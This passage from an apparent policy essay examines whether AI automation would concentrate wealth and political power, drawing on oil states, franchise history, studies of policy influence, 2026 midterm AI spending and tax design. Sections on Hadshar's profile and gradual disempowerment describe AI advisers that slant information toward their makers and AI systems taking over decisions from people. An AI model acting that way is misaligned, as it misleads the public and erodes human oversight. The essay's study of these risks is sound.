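This argument also assumes that, in the long run, incentives usually outweigh culture, law and conscience. *The Intelligence Curse* cites the history of weapons as evidence. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of warriors could carry bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine add that states compete, so a country that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income could fall behind countries that did not.

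How far a country fell behind by paying its people would depend on whether the payments grew with the economy. Suppose capital returns 20% a year, and two fully automated countries each reinvest 80% of their income. If one of them starts paying a tenth of its income to its people and reinvests only 70%, it grows by 14% a year instead of 16%. After 50 years, its economy is less than half the size of its rival's. But if it keeps the payments at their original amount, they take a shrinking share of its income, and its economy is never more than about an eighth smaller than its rival's. Competition is therefore a much stronger argument against giving everyone a share of growth than against meeting everyone's basic needs.

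### What oil states do with their money

The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have worse governments and poorer people than their wealth would suggest. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people, is the closest existing example of a state that doesn't need its people to work.

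Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo. It has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence for their argument, because minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, and a long history of war also helps explain the country's poverty. States that already earn money from oil are a better test.

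Scholars disagree about what rulers do with it. As Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, explain, one school of thought expects them to buy off the population with generous public services. Another expects them to keep the money, because they don't need an educated workforce and may be afraid of one. Each school can point to a country that fits:

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
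| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Deaths per 1,000 live births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

The Oman figures are for child mortality, which normally covers the first five years of life, while the Equatorial Guinea figures are for infant mortality, which covers only the first year. Child mortality includes infant deaths, so comparing the two countries on the same measure would make Equatorial Guinea look even worse.

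Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small entourage controls the oil money, and the state barely functions apart from the security services. Part of the difference between the two countries is timing, since Equatorial Guinea became a major oil producer only in the 1990s, about three decades after Oman. But in 2010 its infant mortality was still above the regional average, even though most countries in the region had far less money.

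### Oman and the threat of revolt

Oil did not make Oman's rulers generous at first. Sultan Said, who ruled when the country discovered oil in the mid-1960s, gave 75% of his 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools produced rebels, and told British diplomats that they had lost India because they "educated the people".

A rebellion against him began anyway in the southern region of Dhofar in 1965, and within three years it had become a Marxist movement that wanted to overthrow the whole regime. By 1970 a second group was raiding towns elsewhere in the country, and British officials feared an imminent takeover. That July, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British support.

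Oman's government spending more than doubled by 1971. The country had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 in 1973, and the number of clinics rose from 13 to 29. Qaboos also spent more on the army, which had defeated the rebels by 1976.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the change to the threat of revolt. An oil ruler normally gains little from schools and clinics but can easily afford them, and will pay for them if he might otherwise lose everything. But Said faced the rebellion for five years without changing course, and policy changed only after his son Qaboos replaced him. Qaboos had complained in private as early as 1966 that his father was cut off from the people, so his own convictions may have mattered too.

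To see whether Oman was typical, Eibl and Hertog studied countries around the world where a mass movement seriously threatened the regime. They compared each with a weighted mix of unthreatened countries whose health or education had followed a similar path before the threat, and tracked the difference for 15 years. Where an oil-rich regime faced a movement that wanted to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Access to health care and education also became more equal.

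They found no consistent improvement in threatened countries without oil, where spending more on soldiers tends to mean spending less on schools. They also found none where the rebels wanted to secede, since better clinics rarely satisfy people who want their own state. The effect is clear for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, of which there were few. Repression increased after all kinds of threats, so rulers who provided welfare generally used force as well. The study does not show whether unthreatened oil states provide less than states without oil, as the intelligence curse would imply.

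Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people in an automated autocracy. The ruler would still gain nothing from people's welfare and could withdraw any concession once the threat had passed. AI surveillance and drones might also prevent such a threat from arising.

Oman is evidence against the claim that concessions don't last. Its left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet its public services are still generous. Eibl and Hertog think that welfare systems survive partly because cutting them would give opponents something to rally around. But that risk only deters a ruler who fears his opponents. If machines could put down any protest, a ruler like Qaboos would have less reason to create such a system, and his successors less reason to keep it.

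### Norway and the dispute over the resource curse

Norway is the standard example of an oil state that serves its people. Its oil fund, which some people see as a model for sharing AI wealth, was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. They quote Steinar Holden, an economist who advised the Norwegian finance ministry, on why Norway's success is hard to copy. The country had been a stable democracy since 1905, and when it found oil it already had little corruption, a reliable legal system and a press that scrutinised the government.

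Norway also gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so it still depends heavily on people who work. Its success is good evidence that strong institutions can manage a windfall, but such institutions have not yet had to do so in a country where hardly anyone's work brings in tax.

Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, as evidence that countries that were already democratic avoid the curse. Masi and Ricciuti compared 12 developing countries with a weighted mix of similar countries, much as Eibl and Hertog did, looking at the period after the rate of oil discoveries peaked rather than after the first discovery. On average, democracy scores were 8% lower than they would otherwise have been. India and Colombia, the only two countries that were highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant change.

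Two countries are not much evidence for a general rule, and Norway was not in the sample. Masi and Ricciuti's suggested explanation also fits AI poorly. They think leaders shut out competitors once discoveries slow down, to keep the remaining oil for themselves, but Drago and Laine expect AI to be a worse curse than oil partly because it can't run out.

Some political scientists doubt that oil harms democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for resource wealth to prevent countries from becoming democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the data and agreed about the period before the 1970s. But for most of that time few countries produced much oil, and in those that did, foreign companies usually kept most of the profits until a wave of nationalisations in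 the 1970s.

After that, the pattern changed. Between 1980 and 2002, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, the remaining countries were five times as likely as producers to become democratic.

Oil therefore seems to have hindered democracy only once governments controlled the money. AI profits currently belong mostly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. A government would resemble a rentier state if it lived off those profits through taxes or ownership. If the companies kept the profits, people would have more reason to worry about the companies' power than about a rentier government.

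The best-supported form of the resource curse is also narrower than the name suggests. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, concludes that petroleum helps authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption. That does not mean oil turns democracies into dictatorships, and Masi and Ricciuti cite several studies in which it made existing democracies more stable.

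Oil can also improve people's lives while weakening democracy. Brock Smith's *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013) finds that major resource discoveries since 1950 raised incomes and education and reduced infant mortality, but harmed democratic institutions. Most other studies find that resource income worsens health and education, but Eibl and Hertog point out that many of them compare oil states with equally rich countries that have no oil. An oil state can become rich before it has trained many doctors, so it looks bad next to a country that became rich by educating its people, though it may still have more doctors than it would have had without oil.

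Oil states therefore give more reason to fear that most people will lose political influence than that they will become poor.

### Why elites let poorer people vote

Drago and Laine think that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. But democracy itself may depend on ordinary people being economically important.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution. Promising money was often not enough, because the elite could stop paying once the danger had passed. The vote made the promise believable because poorer people could then set taxes themselves.

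Their model implies, surprisingly, that elites are more likely to extend the vote when people can only rarely threaten a revolution. Suppose the vote would bring each poor person 10 extra baskets of goods a year, while a revolution would bring 6 because it destroys part of the economy. The elite gives each poor person 10 baskets in years when people could revolt and nothing in other years. If people can revolt in eight years out of ten, they receive an average of 8 baskets a year, more than a revolution would bring, so the elite can stay in power this way. If they can revolt in only one year out of ten, they receive an average of 1 basket. They would then rather revolt when they can, so the elite has to offer them the vote.

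Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party at the time, built a welfare state while Britain extended the vote. If people could never revolt, the elite in the model would give up neither money nor power.

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8% of national output in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. The timing fits the theory, but wages were also catching up with output in the same period. Allen's explanation for that does not depend on political change.

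Other countries provide more direct evidence. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. In Gabon, one of the oil states that Masi and Ricciuti studied, violent protests and strikes in 1990 led the president to accept multiparty politics.

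Elites may also have extended the vote because their values changed, because rival parties wanted new supporters, or because the middle class pushed for reform. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all three probably played a part, especially in giving women the vote, but they think fear of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

Trammell and Patel discuss a pessimistic extension of this theory, citing a 2021 essay by Ben Garfinkel. Industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, so if AI takes that power away, they may lose their political power too. In 1900, workers could shut down a factory by striking, and a government could not fight a major war if its conscripts stayed at home, but neither threat would work against someone with enough robots.

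But people may keep the vote for different reasons than the ones that led elites to extend it. In their model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume that elites cannot take the vote back, reasoning that people are hard to exclude once they have political parties. A leader who wanted to cancel an election today would need officials, police officers and soldiers to cooperate. Automation could make much of that cooperation unnecessary, which would make it easier to exclude people.

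### Pensioners, conscience and the power to disrupt

Rich democracies already spend heavily on people who produce little, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities, so their governments evidently care about more than economic returns. One reason for this spending is that people can have political power without being productive. Pensioners vote, and younger voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves.

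People who cannot vote are less secure. In 2021, the United States temporarily increased its payments to families with children, which cut child poverty by nearly half. Congress let the increase lapse, even though most children have parents who can vote, and child poverty jumped the following year.

Under full automation, almost everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and they would have an overwhelming majority of the votes. That majority would protect them only as long as governments leave office when they lose elections. Automated police could weaken this protection indirectly, by helping a defeated government stay in power.

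Rulers and voters also help people because they think it is right. Drago and Laine write that powerful actors do not care about people "out of the goodness of their heart", which is too strong. Many voters support disability benefits they never expect to claim. Helping people would also take a smaller share of output as output grew, and someone who would refuse to give up half their income for strangers might not mind giving up 1%.

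In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition have no natural stopping point. They note that geopolitical tensions have risen sharply while the world is richer than ever. They are right that abundance does not make everyone generous, but a small tax can pass without everyone's support. The risk is greater if only a few people make the decision, because everyone else then depends on their generosity. In Oman's monarchy, for example, a great deal depended on whether Said or Qaboos ruled.

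Automated armies would also remove the check of human conscience. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials sometimes leak an order they consider wrong. A machine would do neither unless its makers had designed it to.

Trammell and Patel argue that people who aren't needed for production could still have power if they could cause enough disruption. AI might spread this ability widely, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. They hope that societies can find a safer version, in which people have enough power to demand a say but not enough to cause a global catastrophe. They compare this to exercise. Physical work used to keep people fit, but many jobs no longer do, so people go to the gym. Similarly, once work no longer gave people power, a society would have to preserve that power deliberately.

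A lone person who threatens to release a virus is more likely to provoke a crackdown than a welfare programme. A government that pays one blackmailer encourages others, so it has good reason to watch everybody more closely instead. Eibl and Hertog also argue that rulers create lasting welfare programmes only in response to organised movements with mass support, because better services might win over their followers.

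Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, writes that AI seems to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people. This would make mass movements harder to organise but might not stop every lone attacker. The government could then still have reason to fear people, even though they were too closely watched to bargain with it.

Much would depend on how hard automated weapons were to make. If they required scarce chips and huge data centres, a few governments and companies would control them. If anyone could build an effective drone from cheap parts, military power would be more widely spread, though life might also be more dangerous.

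### Where governments get their money

Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue for signs that the curse is taking hold. In 2022, the latest year they give, taxes on companies supplied an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By comparison, oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

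Suppose a country has an output of 100 and taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. If the labour share falls from 60% to 10% and output stays the same, the make-up of its revenue changes dramatically:

| | Labour share 60% | Labour share 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | 18 | 3 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 18 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 21 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |

The government would gain much less from its people's work. Its revenue would also fall unless output grew or it raised the tax on profits, so it would have a strong interest in taxing the owners of the machines, whatever it did with the money.

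The corporate tax share is an imprecise warning sign, because companies that employ millions of people also pay this tax, and a good year for banks would raise the share. It could also miss the early stages of the change, since the leading AI developers still run at a loss. The share of revenue that comes from wages, including payroll taxes, would more directly measure how much a government relies on its people's work.

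Neither figure predicts how a government will treat its people. Norway gets about as large a share of its revenue from oil as the Democratic Republic of Congo gets from mining, but Norwegians could already vote their leaders out when the oil money arrived.

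## How does concentrated wealth relate to concentrated political power?

Norwegians share their country's oil money and choose the government that manages it. Most people in Equatorial Guinea do neither. These two cases make provision and political say look like a package, but a population can have one without the other:

| | People have a real say | People have little or no say |
|---|---|---|
| **Provided for** | Norway | Citizens of the Gulf monarchies |
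| **In want** | India in 1977 | Equatorial Guinea |

The Gulf monarchies provide generously for their citizens but give them little representation. (The migrants who do most of the work have few rights of any kind.) In India in 1977, by contrast, most people were extremely poor, but they voted out a government that had suspended civil liberties two years earlier.

Even so, poor Indians had labour that employers and the state needed. No country has yet had an electorate with neither property nor valuable work. Such an electorate would normally vote itself an income, so it could stay poor only if its government had nothing it could tax, or if winning elections no longer gave voters control. South, the imaginary country whose factories belong to investors in North, could end up with nothing it can tax.

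### Comfort without a say

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the 80,000 Hours problem profile on power concentration. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she described how Americans could come to resemble the Gulf's citizens without losing the vote. In her scenario, small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, relying on AI systems that favour the companies that built them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over who will pay people the most. Voters are getting richer and go along with it. A handful of people decide foreign policy, what to invest in and what information the public sees.

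Voters in this scenario still control the size of their payments, which is enough to keep them out of poverty. Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the gains from AI by default. But she worries that people with no work to withhold would have nothing to bargain with if the government decided to stop.

Money alone probably would not keep voters this quiet. Comfortable people still argue fiercely about abortion, immigration and war. The scenario therefore depends less on the payments than on who picks the candidates and what voters can find out.

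### Hadshar's three routes to extreme power concentration

Rich people can already turn money into power, but they have to do it through other people. Amazon needs about 1.5 million workers, and the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak. Employers have to hire and persuade workers, who can object or resign. If AI could do their work, someone with enough money could get the same things done by paying for more chips. Hadshar therefore expects wealth to convert into power much faster than it does now.

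Her profile, first published in 2025, describes three ways a small group could end up making all the important decisions, and only one of the three requires great wealth.

| Route | Does it need great wealth? | How it helps the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing an institution | No, control of the right systems may be enough | The new rulers can take property and restrict information |
| Economic forces | Yes | Money buys political influence, media and better AI |
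| Interference with what people can know | Not necessarily | People who don't understand what is happening can't organise against it |

Automation reduces how much human cooperation a seizure of power needs, so an official who controlled the right systems could attempt one without a fortune. The Khmer Rouge, which Hadshar cites as an example of what unchecked rulers can do, abolished money and killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979.

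Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and armies are usually slow to adopt new technology. Hadshar finds this slowness less reassuring than it sounds, because armies that rarely adopt new systems get little practice in checking them, and a war or an arms race could then rush them into adopting one.

The economic route includes the intelligence curse, in which governments that depend on AI companies for revenue lose their reasons to serve citizens. In a more extreme version, one country or company grows so much faster than everyone else that it ends up producing nearly everything. If a country with half of world output grew by 15% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would reach 99% in about 42 years. If it grew by 50% a year, it would take about 12 years. But no country has half of world output today, and the leader would also have to stop its technology from spreading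 and give up much of its trade. 80,000 Hours regards this route as quite speculative.

Interference with what people can know may be deliberate, such as when a company hides what its AI can do or uses that AI to lobby each legislator individually. It can also be unplanned, for example if events move too quickly for anyone without the best AI to follow, or if people rely on AI advisers that slightly favour their makers. Hadshar considers this the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it could lead to extreme concentration by itself.

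An invented story in the profile combines all three. By 2032, a company called Apex AI holds three of the nine seats on a council that runs American AI development, and AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a rival. The council's economic models, which run on Apex's systems, predict that blocking it would cause economic collapse and give China the lead. AI advisers built by one of the two companies tell ordinary people who ask that the merger is in the national interest. The proposal fails, though nobody has staged a coup or cancelled an election.

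Researchers disagree about which route to concentrated political power matters most. Tom Davidson puts more weight on deliberate seizures of power, while his colleague Hadshar puts more weight on money and information.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose influence without anyone trying to take it from them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) think that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because people deliberately control them, through voting, strikes and choices about what to buy, but mostly because these institutions cannot function without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

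Competition could gradually remove this dependence through decisions that each seem sensible. Suppose a retailer has staff check the orders its AI system places with suppliers. A rival that skips the check is faster and cheaper, so the retailer eventually drops it too. Similarly, a ministry that lets AI draft its regulations may find that only another AI system can review them in time. As wages shrink, so does the part of the economy that caters to ordinary customers, who currently account for about 70% of American spending. The companies that gain from replacing people also have more money to lobby against rules that would slow the process.

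Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less influence over what happens. They still vote, but officials depend on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and even for explanations of existing law. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because AI operations outbid them for land and energy.

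Unlike in Hadshar's account, the winners here need not be human. Shareholders may not control a company they own if machines make all its decisions. Spreading ownership more widely would therefore not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Even if everyone held an equal share in both retailers, each retailer would still be under pressure to drop the human check.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explicitly treats people's loss of influence as permanent only if they also lose every realistic means of restoring it. A ministry could take back the work of writing regulations if it still had officials who knew how, but it might not be able to if it had trained nobody for thirty years.

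Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so he finds it implausible that they would slide into powerlessness without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They argue that resistance in one area is hard to sustain because pressure comes from the others, as when companies use their profits to change both the law and public opinion.

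American voters have not been passive so far. In November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data centre development, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But a data centre is much easier to notice and oppose than a change in how a ministry drafts its rules. Jedlička's alternative isn't especially comforting either, since he expects major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives.

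### Does money already buy policy?

When a government does what rich people want, it may be responding to them, or everyone else may want the same thing. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) tried to separate these explanations. They collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, where households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

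The table gives their estimates of influence. A figure of 0.76 means that going from the lowest to the highest level of support raises the estimated chance of adoption by 76 percentage points.

| | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

After accounting for the views of affluent citizens and the positions of interest groups, Gilens and Page found that average citizens seemed to have almost no influence on policy. But the views of average and affluent citizens were highly correlated (0.78), so their separate effects are hard to estimate. All three factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in which policies the government adopted.

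Critics pointed out that affluent and middle-income Americans usually want the same policies. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, examined how often each group got its way. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* reports that majorities of the two groups agreed about nine times out of ten. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent won 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), found that even where the two groups differed in their level of support, policy ended up about where it would have if politicians had listened only to the middle-income group.

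Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, answered that when people get what they want because the affluent happen to agree, this is not evidence that they have any influence. The distinction would matter a great deal under full automation, because the owners of the machines and everyone else might still agree on clean air or crime but would have directly opposed interests in how much to tax the machines.

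Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, has since raised a more basic problem. Some of Gilens's earlier work looked only at policies on which income groups disagreed, which seems like the natural way to find out whom politicians obey. A reader's comment on Gelman's *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires…”?* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. Imagine a government that gives rich and poor people's views exactly equal weight:

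| Policy | Poor people in favour | Rich people in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across all four policies, adoption is more likely when more poor people support the policy. Someone who looked only at B and C, where the groups disagree, would see a 50% chance of adoption for each and conclude that neither group had any influence. Gilens and Page did not restrict their data to disagreements, but Enns argues that other common methods can be just as misleading.

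Enns finds that proposals are more likely to become law when affluent people favour them more than poorer people do. The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks this sounds close to the usual belief that the rich have more influence. Enns doubts that the pattern is an advantage for affluent people at all, partly because it holds even for proposals that most of them oppose.

They agree that these surveys reveal very little about the truly rich. Gilens and Page had defended their stand-in for the rich by citing a survey in which the opinions of the top 2% of earners closely matched those of the top 10%. But a high earner can share all of a billionaire's opinions and still lack a billionaire's access to politicians. The evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence, and it leaves open how much influence billionaires have.

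### The AI industry's money in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterm elections are more informative about very large fortunes. Leading the Future, a campaign group that wants light regulation of AI, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million.

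NDTV Profit counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future, with two races still undecided, and for 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Leading the Future's higher success rate is misleading because many of its candidates had safe seats. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the news site Transformer, Hashim (2026) judged that the industry's groups had done badly while those favouring safety rules had done very well. Leading the Future lost in South Carolina, which Hashim describes as the only competitive race it entered.

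Leading the Future's best-known success came in June, when it spent about $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. Even this victory may have gained Leading the Future little. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the winner has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

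Elon Musk spent over $445 million, more than either group. About $224 million of that supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every statewide race, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

These results are good evidence that money cannot reliably win elections against strong public feeling, but weaker evidence that it cannot buy policy. Hashim thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, so the industry's candidates may simply have been caught in a Democratic landslide. Blocking a law is also easier than passing one, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's older suggestion that business groups tend to win when few people are paying attention, whereas a great many people were paying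 attention to AI in 2026.

Voters were also choosing partly between candidates whom different parts of the AI industry preferred, so this was not a contest between money and the public. Public First's main organisation had raised $80 million, half of it from the AI company Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

The industry's own workers have provided one check on its spending. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff objected. The staff had leverage because OpenAI still needs them. An AI company that had automated its research would no longer face that kind of pressure.

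### Why power may stay dispersed

The world today is far from an extreme concentration of wealth or power. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output. Several companies and at least two governments are competing to build the most capable AI, and a lead is worth less if rivals catch up within months. Models that anyone can download also make it harder for one developer to control access, though running millions of copies still takes a lot of compute.

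The main threat to this balance is AI that improves AI. If the first company to automate its research pulled far ahead, its rivals might never catch up. But those gains could also run out quickly, or AI might turn out to be less useful for persuasion and strategy than people fear. A would-be ruler would also have to trust the AI, and using it to take over a country looks much riskier if people doubt that AI systems reliably do what their makers want.

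Most powerful people also have a strong interest in preventing a single winner. Suppose ten equally matched companies and governments each have a 10% chance of gaining total control. Each would then have a 90% chance of losing its current power, so all but the most reckless should prefer an agreement that stops any of them from winning. Such an agreement could fail if one of them believed it was well ahead, or if each feared that another was about to move first. 80,000 Hours warns that talking about the danger could itself set off a scramble for power. It also notes that more government oversight of AI companies would make a takeover by a company harder but could make one by officials easier.

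Dispersed power would not necessarily give most people a say. Ten organisations could keep one another in check for decades while ignoring everyone else. In Hadshar's milder scenarios, a fairly broad set of companies and governments makes the decisions, but elections hardly affect those decisions. Rivalry would help the public mainly if some of the rivals needed public support.

### A cause, a consequence or a separate harm?

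People who worry about AI and wealth tend to treat three separate claims as one, and the answer differs for each. A widening wealth gap is one of several causes of concentrated political power. *AI in an Age of Oligarchy* (Krugman, 2026) argues that it is also an effect, because America's richest people benefit from policies, such as low taxes on capital, that make them richer. The midterms suggest that wealth leads to political power less than many people fear, at least while voters are alert and companies still depend on their staff.

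Political power probably affects wealth more than wealth affects political power, because property is a legal right that somebody has to enforce. A government can take a billionaire's shares by passing a law, while a billionaire who wants a different law has to persuade, pay or replace the people who make it. Equatorial Guinea's ruling family became rich by controlling the state. Ada could likewise gain more from controlling the island's council than from owning another mill.

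Widespread poverty in a rich, automated country would mostly result from the majority losing political power. A majority that still controlled the tax system would be unlikely to let itself go hungry when a small tax could prevent it. Poor countries are the main exception, since their voters could keep full control of their government and still be unable to tax the foreigners who own the machines.

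Losing political influence is a separate harm that payments don't repair. Larger payments could resolve any complaint that the comfortable Americans in Hadshar's scenario have about distribution, but those Americans would still be unable to stop a war they opposed.

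## Which policies could give the majority a lasting share?

A majority that controls the tax system can vote itself an income, but it needs something to tax and a way to share the money that will outlast the next election. Rich countries get more of their revenue from wages than from any other source, and full automation would remove those wages.

### Why growth alone may not be enough

Even partial automation could strain European budgets. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model what happens in the European Union when machines take over another 5% of tasks in private business and 2.5% in public services. Output grows by 12%, yet government deficits widen by nearly 1% of output if schools, hospitals and other services grow as fast as people want them to. European countries tax labour more heavily than capital, so their revenue lags when income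 shifts from labour to capital.

The squeeze on public budgets in this model is mild. Public services could still grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, although people would want them to grow by 11.3%. But if foreigners own the new machines, the deficit can widen even when governments don't improve services, because they don't collect tax on much of the new income. Countries that own few machines face the same problem on a larger scale.

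Full automation would be far harder on a tax system built around wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages could raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + ε × s)

Here s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5, a wage tax can raise at most 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, 9.5% when it is 10%, and about 1% when it is 1%. All American taxes together now raise about 25% of output.

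### What each tax falls on

| Tax on | Who pays | What it discourages | Yield if wages disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | Workers | Paid work | Almost none |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, including owners | Buying things instead of making them at home | High while people do most of the spending |
| Capital | Owners of machines, buildings and shares | Saving and investing | High, if capital stays in the country |
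| Inheritance | Heirs | Saving for heirs, but less than other capital taxes | High, but only when owners die |
| Land | Landowners | Nothing, if it leaves out buildings and improvements | No more than land earns |
| Compute and robots | Owners of the hardware | Building more of it | High, if the hardware stays |
| AI services | Their buyers | Using AI | Disputed |

Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes for the period when machines do most of the work but people still do most of the spending. Suppose Ada has saved 1,000 baskets when the island introduces a 25% tax on purchases. Her savings now buy only 800, as if the tax had taken a fifth of them on the first day. Provided the rate never changes, she gains nothing by spending sooner, so the tax doesn't discourage her from building more boats, whereas a tax on the boats' earnings would.

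If American governments raised all their present revenue this way, the rate would be about 37.5%. The rate could go much higher under full automation, since there would be no paid work left to discourage. Evasion and home production would limit it. For example, an owner whose robots built him a house might never buy anything the government could tax.

A consumption tax collects little from a very rich person who spends little. Someone who earns $1 billion a year and lives on $10 million would pay $3.75 million under the 37.5% consumption tax, but $250 million under a 25% tax on income. Korinek and Lockwood answer that the government will collect the rest when the money is eventually spent. Trammell and Patel object that the rich may wait for a government that lowers the rate, and that in the meantime they keep the power that comes with owning the machines. That is the main reason Trammell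 and Patel prefer a steeply progressive tax on capital itself.

They also suggest taxing large inheritances heavily and topping up small ones. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so taxing it should do relatively little to discourage saving. But an inheritance tax comes only once in a generation, so it is less able to keep fortunes close when returns are high. The two families in the earlier example, the Savers and the Spenders, started with equal fortunes and reinvested 80% and 50% of their returns. At a 5% return, the Savers are 1.5 times as rich after 30 years, and a 40% inheritance tax on them alone would put them slightly behind. At a 20% return, they are almost five times as rich, and the same tax would still leave them about three times as rich.

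A land tax would avoid most of these difficulties, because nobody can move an acre abroad or stop producing it. But the tax can never raise more than the land earns, since nobody would want to own an acre that rents for $100 a year and is taxed at $120. Natural resources earn 5% of income, which is only one fifth of what American taxes raise now, though this limit would rise if machines made land scarcer. Assessors would also have to value a field separately from its irrigation system, although the two sell together.

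Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other things that are fixed in supply or protected from competition, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and monopoly profits. Taxing these discourages little or no useful activity. Identifying them is hard, because a high profit may instead be the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

### Taxing machines directly

Taxes on robots, compute and tokens (the small units of text that AI models read and produce) have different effects. A compute tax falls on equipment, so companies buy less of it, while a token tax falls on what the equipment produces. Korinek and Lockwood would charge the token tax only to final consumers, like a normal sales tax. If a bakery had to pay it on the AI system that orders its flour, the cost would go into the price of bread and customers would pay tax on it again.

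A tax on machines can also protect workers while they still have jobs. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka find that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. This reason for the tax no longer applies when machines can do the manual jobs too.

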